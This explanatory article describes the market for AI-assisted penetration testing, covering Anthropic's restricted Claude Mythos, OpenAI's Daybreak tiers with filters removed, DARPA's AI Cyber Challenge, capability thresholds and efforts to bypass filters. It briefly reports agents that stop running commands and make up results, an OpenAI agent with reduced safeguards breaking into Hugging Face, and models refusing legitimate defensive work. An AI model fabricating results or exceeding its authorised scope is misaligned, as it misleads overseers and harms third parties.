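# Competition between AI labs and specialist vendors in AI-assisted offensive security

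## What is sold, who sells it and who buys it

Offensive security is the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission, to find and prove its weaknesses before an enemy does. For decades consultants and freelance researchers did this work largely by hand. AI systems now do a growing part of it, and several kinds of company sell them. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, sell access to models that can find and exploit flaws in software. Specialist vendors, whose main business is a security-testing product, sell finished tests, some of which run on a lab's model.

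### From a possible flaw to a proven one

Suppose a web shop's software checks that customers have logged in before they download an invoice, but not that the invoice is theirs. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw, in this case to get another customer's name and address. If a payment module shared by thousands of shops has a flaw that its maker does not know about, that flaw is a zero-day. The term also covers a flaw that attackers were already using on the day it became public.

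The shop can pay for a penetration test, in which it hires testers to attack its own systems and report what succeeded. The contract sets the scope, which is the systems and actions the shop authorises. This might include its website but not the card processor's servers, because the shop doesn't own them. The maker of the payment module is more likely to offer a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for each valid vulnerability they report.

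Testers have long used scanners, programs that run a fixed set of checks. A scanner might report that the shop is running a version of its payment module with a known flaw. Somebody still has to find out whether an attacker could reach that flaw in this shop. The scanner would probably miss the invoice problem, because no catalogue of known flaws contains a mistake that the shop's programmer made last month.

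*The Rise of AI Pentesting Agents* (Cankurt, 2026) describes an AI agent as working in a loop. The agent looks at the state of the target, picks an action, runs it, reads the result and repeats, changing its approach when a guess fails. On the bicycle shop, it might open two test accounts, use one to request the other's invoice, and attach that invoice to its report. The customer then gets a demonstration of the flaw rather than a scanner's list of possible flaws to look into.

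To do this over many hours, a model needs a harness, which is software that gives it tools, divides the work and checks the results. A single network scan can return thousands of lines, enough to push earlier findings out of the model's working memory, so many harnesses use a planner that reads only summaries and gives each narrow task to an agent that starts with an empty working memory. Cankurt reports that, on a set of 14 real vulnerabilities, one such design did 4.3 times better than agents working alone. A harness also has to catch a failure that researchers described in 2025, in which the agent stops running commands and makes up the results. These findings come from models that are now old. It is an open question how much a harness still adds to a 2026 model, and the specialists' margins depend on the answer.

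### The layers of the market

The AI labs supply the underlying models and charge by the token, a fragment of text, so the bill grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. Unlike most software companies, they also have trouble telling legitimate customers from criminals, because a request to break into a bicycle shop's systems can look the same whether it comes from the shop's tester or from a thief.

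AI labs can limit misuse by training a model to refuse certain requests, or by adding system-level safeguards, which are filters and monitors outside the model that block or flag requests and outputs. OpenAI uses both, and acknowledges in *Path to Astra* (2026) that they will sometimes slow or stop legitimate defensive work. Labs therefore offer a separate product called trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer refusals or safeguards. The two main examples are Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak, which includes models that refuse less. Testers who cannot get trusted access, or do not want to apply for it, can use an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.

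Product vendors build on the models and add the harness. They include XBOW, a specialist that runs on the labs' models, and Horizon3.ai and its rivals, which test whole networks. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's funding totals for Armadin, Horizon3.ai, XBOW, Novee and Terra Security add up to about $738 million as of March 2026. Novee has trained its own model for attack work, which leaves it less exposed to a lab's prices and access rules. The vendors also compete with free software. Cankurt counted at least 39 open-source testing agents in April 2026, and some are little more than text files that configure Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

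Testing firms such as Bishop Fox and NetSPI sell human testing, increasingly alongside automation. Bug-bounty platforms such as HackerOne connect software makers with outside researchers. Both have reason to worry about price, because a conventional penetration test typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, while XBOW's automated tests start at $6,000. Resilient Cyber compares that price with a $150,000 annual contract for human testers, which overstates the saving because $6,000 buys only one test. Monthly tests at the entry price would cost $72,000 a year, still less than half the price of the annual contract.

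The buyers are companies that run systems, software makers that want to find flaws in their code before others do, and governments. The US National Security Agency uses Horizon3.ai's product to run a continuous testing programme, and the Department of Health and Human Services works with the testing firm Trail of Bits on flaws in medical devices. Much of the demand arises because companies change their software daily but test it only a few times a year. Attackers are also exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure. One tracker cited by Resilient Cyber puts the time to first use in attacks at 84 days in 2018 and under 24 hours in recent observations.

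The same firm can operate in several layers. Google trains frontier models and sells access to them. It also uses a competitor's model as a partner in Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shares Mythos. Google's own bug-finding system, Big Sleep, does the same kind of work as Mythos. Its venture arm has backed Armadin, whose founder, Kevin Mandia, built Mandiant, the security firm Google bought for $5.4 billion. A specialist that builds on a lab's model is in a weaker position, because its supplier can enter the same market.

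### Why attack came before defence

Labs improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task thousands of times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a cheap automatic test can tell success from failure. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues that attack supplies such a test and defence does not. For example, a script can check whether an attack on a shop retrieved a stranger's invoice. Showing that the shop is safe would require ruling out every path an attacker might take, including those that exploit careless staff. A successful attack proves that a hole exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that the shop is safe, because the attacker may not have been good enough.

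Running the old exploit again and checking that the rest of the program behaves as before partly tests a patch. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that when researchers reviewed 630 AI-written patches by hand, between 20 and 40% were wrong even though they had passed every automated check. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents write patches for a set of known flaws, which cost about $341 in model fees. Checking those patches by hand took two person-weeks.

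Montenegro goes further and argues that no amount of progress in models will give defence the missing signal, which seems too strong. Even in the sample of 630, most patches did not have the hidden fault, and Montenegro grants that some defences are easy to check, such as a blocked path between two parts of a network. Some attacks are also hard to check. A crash is clear evidence of a flaw, but the invoice counts as one only because the shop never meant to show it, and a program needs that rule before it can score the attempt. Montenegro's employer, Futurum, also sells research and advice to many technology companies, including some in the article. Still, the weaker claim holds up well and explains a good deal about what is on sale, because a buyer can check a vendor's claim to have broken in much more easily than a claim to have kept everyone out.

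### The AI Cyber Challenge

The market began with a public contest in defensive security. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to develop systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human intervention. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated model credits. Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems ran for about 143 hours on real programs into which the organisers had planted vulnerabilities. To prove a flaw, a system had to produce an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, but it did not have to take control of the program, as a full exploit would. A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two, and both were worth less the longer a team took.

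Together, the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to the corrected figures in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. At the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which run from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The comparison is widely repeated but misleading. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives $152 as the cost of one scoring success, which could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on somebody else's bug report or a bundle linking such items. Several teams could score on the same flaw. Total spending on computing and models was $359,000, so each distinct flaw, real or planted, cost roughly $5,000 to find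 and process. That is still cheap, but it excludes two years of the teams' work.

Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks, on the same challenges. Under laboratory conditions it could find 34 of the 63 flaws. It found 30 of 40 in C but only 4 of 23 in Java, where an input usually has to be meaningful to the program before it can do any harm. So language models contributed to the result mainly by finding flaws that fuzzing misses.

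Reliability explains much of the remaining difference in scores. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won with 392.8 points against 219.4 for Trail of Bits, largely because its system kept running after those of its closest rivals had stopped. Zhang and colleagues think a system that only applied standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it hadn't broken down. This is encouraging for vendors that sell harnesses, though the evidence dates from a time when models were weaker.

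DARPA then offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important real software. By March 2026, according to the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and had earned $830,000. Theori, which came third, sells its system as Xint. Trail of Bits keeps its system, Buttercup, open source, and its research director, Trent Brunson, said that commercialising it would "fundamentally" change the company. All seven teams agreed to publish their code, but much of it depended on the contest's infrastructure, so people around Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS, a common framework that can run any of the systems. The team used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, according to Diecks.

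The labs thus helped pay for systems that now compete with their own. Brunson, who has an interest in saying so, told Cybersecurity Dive that a company might spend $50,000 to $75,000 on tokens for Claude without noticing and find only trivial bugs. But despite its technical success, Theori had signed fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure, which suggests that a low price is not enough to win cautious buyers.

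### Capability thresholds

A lab that sells hacking ability also has to decide how much of it is too dangerous to sell. To do this, the large labs have written safety frameworks, which commit them in advance to certain precautions. The frameworks rely mainly on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds for cybersecurity, both concerning severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

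OpenAI rates a model High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating operations from start to finish against reasonably hardened targets or by automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". OpenAI then requires strong protection against theft of the model, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company.

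Critical also has two branches. In the first, a tool-equipped model can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human intervention. In the second, a model given only a high-level goal can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets. At this level, the precautions apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. The 2025 text calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

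A model can reach the High cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter, which is also what customers of an AI penetration test pay for. A lab cannot make a much better testing model and stay clear of the threshold, so the commercial question becomes who may use the model and with which safeguards. OpenAI makes that judgement about its own models. An internal group of its leaders makes a recommendation, company leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

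OpenAI deployed the first model it treated as High in February 2026 and designated its first Critical model, Astra, on 1 September. Two weeks earlier, it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would change the framework.

### The main firms and events

| Firm | Layer | Product | How it is priced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Model supplier | Claude models, including the restricted Mythos | By the token |
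| OpenAI | Model supplier | GPT models; Daybreak for vetted security users | By the token |
| Google | Model supplier | Gemini models | By the token |
| DeepSeek | Model supplier (open-weight) | V4-Pro | Free to download; users pay for computing |
| XBOW | Product vendor | Automated penetration tests of applications | From $6,000 a test |
| Horizon3.ai | Product vendor | NodeZero, automated tests of networks | Recurring contracts |
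| Armadin | Product vendor | Teams of attacking agents | Contracts with large companies |
| Novee | Product vendor | Testing with its own attack model | Contracts with enterprises |
| Theori | Product vendor | Xint, a flaw-finder for code | Contracts with businesses |
| Trail of Bits | Testing firm | Security consulting; Buttercup | Buttercup is free; clients pay for projects |
| Bishop Fox, NetSPI | Testing firms | Human testers with automation | By engagement or contract |
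| HackerOne | Bug-bounty platform | Bounty programmes for software makers | Makers pay researchers per valid flaw |

The main events up to November 2026:

- June 2025: XBOW's system took first place in a HackerOne ranking of bug hunters.
- 8 August 2025: DARPA announced the winners of the AI Cyber Challenge.
- November 2025: XBOW began to sell single tests from $6,000.
- 10 December 2025: OpenAI warned that its coming models might reach High. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).
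- February 2026: OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High.
- March 2026: Armadin announced $189.9 million in funding, and XBOW another $120 million.
- April 2026: Anthropic launched Project Glasswing and gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos.
- 16 July 2026: Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI traced the attack to its own unreleased technology. The models had been running with reduced safeguards in an internal test, as the company explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.
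- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
- 10 August 2026: OpenAI split Daybreak into a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attack research.
- 18 August 2026: OpenAI confirmed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).
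- 3 September 2026: OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with the new protections set out in *Safety overview* (2026).
- 5 November 2026: GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security agents, joined the announcements on OpenAI's *Safety* news page.

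## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said that it did not plan to put it on general sale. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding flaws in widely used software. The model established Anthropic's reputation in offensive security, although most of the people who wanted it could not buy it. Fortune (2026) reported that in March Anthropic had accidentally published a draft announcement, which warned that models like this one would soon let attackers outpace defenders.

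### Where the hacking ability came from

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* calls the model's strength in security a "direct result" of its general ability with code. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economic study of the programme, attributes it to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Both accounts rely on Anthropic's own statements, but they make sense. A model that can follow how a large program passes data from one part to another can also notice where a check is missing. An agent that repairs a program by running it, reading the error and trying again can use the same loop to get an attack to work.

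If this is right, any lab that makes its models better at programming will also make them better at hacking, whether it wants to or not. The lab also can't easily remove the hacking ability without making the models worse at programming.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three examples of flaws the model had found. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Linux, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine. The developers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement.

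### What outside tests found

Anthropic picked those examples, so outside tests are a better guide. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses exercises in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

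Each exercise tests one skill, but a real attack combines many, so AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from initial reconnaissance to full control. It estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. However, nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access.

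The model failed on a second simulation, of an industrial site. A month later, AISI tested a newer version, which completed the company network simulation in six of ten attempts and the industrial site in three, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners had been using this stronger version since April, so the first results understated the capabilities available to them.

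*ExploitBench* (2026), by the security researchers Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, tests how well AI models turn a known flaw into a working exploit. It uses 41 old flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model gets the flawed version and the patch, then tries to demonstrate a progression of 16 abilities that ends with running any code it chooses. A program checks each ability, so the score doesn't depend on human judgment.

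Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did so with the same harness, the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so twice with OpenAI's own harness, which suggests that a better model helped much more than a better harness on this task. Weaker models never gained a foothold inside V8. GPT-5.5 and the public Claude and Gemini models usually did, but could not escape the sandbox, a barrier that stops a flaw in V8 from exposing the rest of the program.

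Cheng and Lucas work for Anthropic, which ran its own models on the test and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley to verify. The Decoder reported that on the public leaderboard, Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of the 16 abilities (62%) and GPT-5.5 averaged 5.51 (34%). Mosk gives scores from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from OpenAI that show a smaller but still large gap: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, then Anthropic's best public model. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

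### The terms of Project Glasswing

Anthropic named eleven launch partners: Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic did not name them. It expected partners to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing their source code, secure the devices on their networks and run penetration tests. Partners agreed to share what they learned as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days.

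The programme included up to $100 million in usage credits. Once those ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation.

Suppose a partner wants to audit a product with 10 million lines of code, in 20,000 files of 500 lines each, and assigns a separate agent to each file. Each agent reads 200,000 tokens, including the file, the code around it and the results of its own tests, and writes 10,000. (These figures are illustrative, and a real audit could easily use several times more or less.) Together the agents read 4 billion tokens, which costs $100,000, and write 200 million, which costs $25,000. The total is $125,000, before any discounts and not counting the work of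 checking the findings. That is a little less than the $150,000 annual contract for human testers that Resilient Cyber used for comparison. The free credits would cover 800 such audits, or 16 for each of the original 50 or so partners, so a large software maker could use them to search its main products several times.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attackers got into it, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members included suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands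 Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters against misuse. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity filters off, went to Glasswing partners. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which would reduce the cost of the audit above to $50,000.

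When the filters detect a request about hacking or a few other dangerous subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and admitted that some of the requests would be harmless. In its own tests, the filters stopped Fable from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody in those tests tried to bypass them. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no method that worked on every kind of request. AISI made some progress towards one in a short trial. Within weeks, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend both models temporarily.

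In August Anthropic began selling the results of Mythos without direct access to the model. Customers on its Enterprise plans could run Mythos inside Claude Security, its code scanner, and Anthropic started working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the main danger comes from letting users steer the model. A customer who receives only a suggested patch can't ask for an exploit instead. The reasoning is sound, and the arrangement also takes Anthropic further into the specialists' business of selling finished security work.

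On 6 October, Anthropic replaced its invitation list for direct access with three tiers that security teams can apply for. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| Tier | Security work it allows | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, checking whether suspected flaws are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
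| Red Team | Penetration tests, developing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized | Attack tests on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Up to 25 |

Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier. Applicants for the two upper tiers must run background checks on their staff and use company-controlled devices. All tiers ban extortion, attacks that knock a service offline, mass destruction of data and physical damage. Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Everyone else can use the public models to review code and patch known problems, but the filters on those models "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*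 (2026).

The rules on serving customers matter most to specialist vendors. By default, an approved company may use the model only on its own systems. A testing firm that wants to use it for clients needs separate approval, and its staff must operate the model and review whatever the client receives. A vendor can build the model into a product, but only a defensive one whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for other kinds of products. A company that sells fully automated penetration tests would therefore seem to need employees to check every report, which would reduce its savings from automation.

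Anthropic also offers approved customers support beyond access to the model. Since June, it has offered trusted security teams, on request, the tools it developed to help Glasswing partners find flaws faster. In August, it set up a fund of $35 million in credits for groups that help secure open-source software. In October, it added free scans for open-source projects and a programme for critical infrastructure operators, which includes on-site engineers.

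By November the current versions were Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again a single model with different filters. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the audit that would have cost $125,000 in April now costs $40,000. The Mythos name is now a poor guide to ability, and security teams that apply to Anthropic are mainly applying for looser filters. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scores 67.6% on a test of complete attacks when Anthropic turns its filters off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers could use.

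### The case for a head start

Anthropic's main argument for restriction is that it gives defenders with early access time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model. In June, it expected many other companies to have equally capable models within six to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. Defenders need the time because flaws take longer to repair than to find. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real, tell the software's maker, write a patch and get users to install it, and Anthropic said these steps had become the bottleneck.

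Evidence suggests that the partners used their time well. Mosk finds that firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, compared with Chinese and Russian firms without access. But Anthropic (2026) conceded when it launched its open-source scans in October that risk had not yet fallen enough.

A head start helps only the defenders who get it, which weakens the argument for restricted release. Anthropic estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the best tools, but only about 200 organisations had them after the June expansion. Anthropic also found that its public models could build exploits with their safeguards off, although not as many as Mythos Preview. This makes withholding one model less likely to hold attackers back for long, but it is also a reason to get good tools to defenders quickly.

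Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic went from calling the model too disruptive for existing safeguards to selling a public version in less than three months. The model's hacking ability stayed restricted for longer. The public version did not include it, and outsiders could not apply to use it directly until October.

### Who gains from restriction

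Selective access lets a private company influence which of its customers' competitors fall behind. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) is by a security tester outside the programme who ran into new blocks on the public Claude model in the same month that Anthropic's chosen partners got the stronger model. Congressman Josh Gottheimer objected in May that no contract should stop a partner from warning others about urgent risks. Anthropic told Quartz (2026) that it had changed its rules to let partners share key information outside the programme.

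Anthropic gave a fuller answer in October, when it published its criteria for access. A small testing firm, for example, can qualify for the Red Team tier with a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and one recent piece of evidence from a client job. The published criteria address much of the complaint about favouritism but do less to limit Anthropic's power over its competitors. A vendor that wants to build Mythos into a product has to tell Anthropic what the product does and who uses it, even if the product competes with Claude Security. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. At the launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over this kind of work, but the October rules leave the decisions with Anthropic and, in the top tier, the US government.

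A related complaint is that restriction favours companies that were already large. All the launch partners are based in the United States, and two of them, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. According to Epoch AI, Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including Mythos Preview, had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Smaller competitors could not get the same advantage. Independent bug hunters had no access to Mythos at first, and individuals can still apply only for the Defense tier, which doesn't cover developing exploits.

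Anthropic can reply that it made sense to start with the makers of widely used software, because a flaw in Windows or Chrome endangers far more people than one in a start-up's product. That justifies giving Microsoft the model to repair Windows, but it is a weaker reason for giving a security company a lead over its rivals, unless the company uses the model only on its own code. Funding was also uneven. Open-source groups got $4 million in donations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for the whole programme, though some of those credits also went to open-source work and the August fund later narrowed the gap.

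Critics suspected that the alarm was partly a form of marketing. Shares in several security companies fell after Fortune revealed the model, and Anthropic published a 244-page description of a model it was not selling, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Axios noted that selective access also let Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from their strongest models while both were considering going public.

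The best evidence for this suspicion is about finding flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, reported that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their lead saw no evidence that the model found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. The security start-up AISLE says that even small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. Epoch AI adds that the $100 million in credits may partly explain the surge in discoveries after April, since partners with that much free computing would probably have found more flaws with an older model too.

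But Epoch AI also concludes that the model's abilities were not just hype, because the jump in building exploits shows up clearly in tests that Anthropic did not design. Building exploits also helps with finding flaws, since a model that can confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it gives its users fewer false alarms to check. Anthropic's warning about attacks was therefore largely justified, even though it was also good for business. Its announcement that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws is weaker evidence of a leap, because Anthropic did not say how many an older model would have found with the same budget.

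## OpenAI's Daybreak and its models that refuse less

On 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos, OpenAI responded with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer security requests. Users had to verify their identity to get access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift from restricting what models can do towards checking who gets the most sensitive abilities. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic had picked about 50 organisations.

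The programme behind GPT-5.4-Cyber was already two months old when the model launched. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme on 5 February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The programme combined stronger safeguards for ordinary users with a trial of looser access for vetted defenders. Mythos may have influenced when OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, but a lab is unlikely to plan, train and test a new version of a model in seven days.

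| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Trusted Access for Cyber | |
| 7 April | | Mythos Preview, for Glasswing partners |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, in limited preview | |
| 9 June | | Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners |
| 10 August | GPT-5.6-Cyber; Daybreak Blue and Red | |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | |
| 6 October | | Three access tiers open to applications |
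| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber | |

GPT-5.5-Cyber appeared two weeks after the general model GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) dates its release to June, after the preview. By then OpenAI had named its security work Daybreak and offered three levels of access. C# Corner's *OpenAI Unveils “Daybreak”* lists these as the ordinary model, the same model with safeguards adjusted for verified defenders, and the Cyber model for penetration tests and similar work. In August the two upper levels became Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

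The August launch came three days after OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI was therefore delaying a stronger model while loosening restrictions on a weaker one. It argued that defenders had less and less time to prepare for attacks carried out entirely by AI. In April, Anthropic had made much the same argument for giving defenders a head start.

### What each tier removes

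Daybreak Blue gives vetted users a general model, initially GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that normally screen security requests. The filters sit outside the model, so OpenAI can switch them off for individual customers. But Sol's training also makes it refuse some requests, such as those to attack a live system, even with the filters off. So OpenAI trained a second model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less, and supplies it through Daybreak Red.

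OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, and turning an ordinary account into an administrator's. The score is the share of requests the model carries out.

| Model and access | Filters outside the model | Refusals trained into the model | Requests completed |
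|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | On | Normal | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Off | Normal | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Off | Reduced | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | Off | Reduced further | 95.0% |

Sol would complete 15 out of 1,000 such requests with ordinary access and 20 with the filters removed. The model that refuses less, also without the filters, would complete 950.

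Sol refuses 980 of the 1,000 requests by itself, which leaves the filters very little to stop, so the test can't show how much they would catch if the model complied. Blue is useful for work that Sol will do but the filters sometimes block, such as analysing malware or checking a patch. OpenAI recommends it as the starting point for most defenders. For them, a completion rate on ordinary defensive requests would be more informative than the one OpenAI published.

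OpenAI advertised its new model as refusing less, although labs often cite refusals as evidence of safety. It said that security researchers had run into persistent refusals with GPT-5.5-Cyber and that the new model addressed the problem. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models generally, including those from other labs.

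In one of OpenAI's published examples, the user asks for a tool that gets past a Mac's protection for stored passwords and reads the browser's login data. The request doesn't mention a purpose or the owner's permission. Sol refuses with or without the filters, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refuses, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answers. OpenAI now decides who should get an answer mostly when it reviews applications for access, rather than during the conversation. If a criminal takes over an approved account, GPT-5.6-Cyber itself will refuse only about one in twenty advanced requests.

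A model can also have a high completion rate without giving answers that work. Penligent, which sells an AI testing tool, distinguishes four levels of evidence and argues that OpenAI's rate mainly concerns the lowest. A penetration test has to reach the highest by showing that the flaw does real damage despite realistic protections. The completion rate also counts every refusal as a failure, so a model that agreed to everything would score 100%. OpenAI's announcement has no matching figure for requests that a model should refuse even from a vetted tester, such as help with extortion.

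### Who gets in, and on what terms

Applicants to Daybreak have to verify their identity, make legal attestations about their work and keep to approved uses. They need separate approval for Red. OpenAI monitors how customers use the models, and since 1 September it has required every individual account to have a hardware security key, a small device that the user must have in hand to log in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. By default, requests to GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's programming interface must also come from networks that OpenAI has approved.

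Other precautions are optional. OpenAI strongly encourages customers of Codex, its coding agent, to turn on a mode that reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out and can block destructive ones. It also recommends running security agents in isolated environments without access to the open internet, and regularly testing the isolation. OpenAI had learned how much isolation matters from the Hugging Face breach in July.

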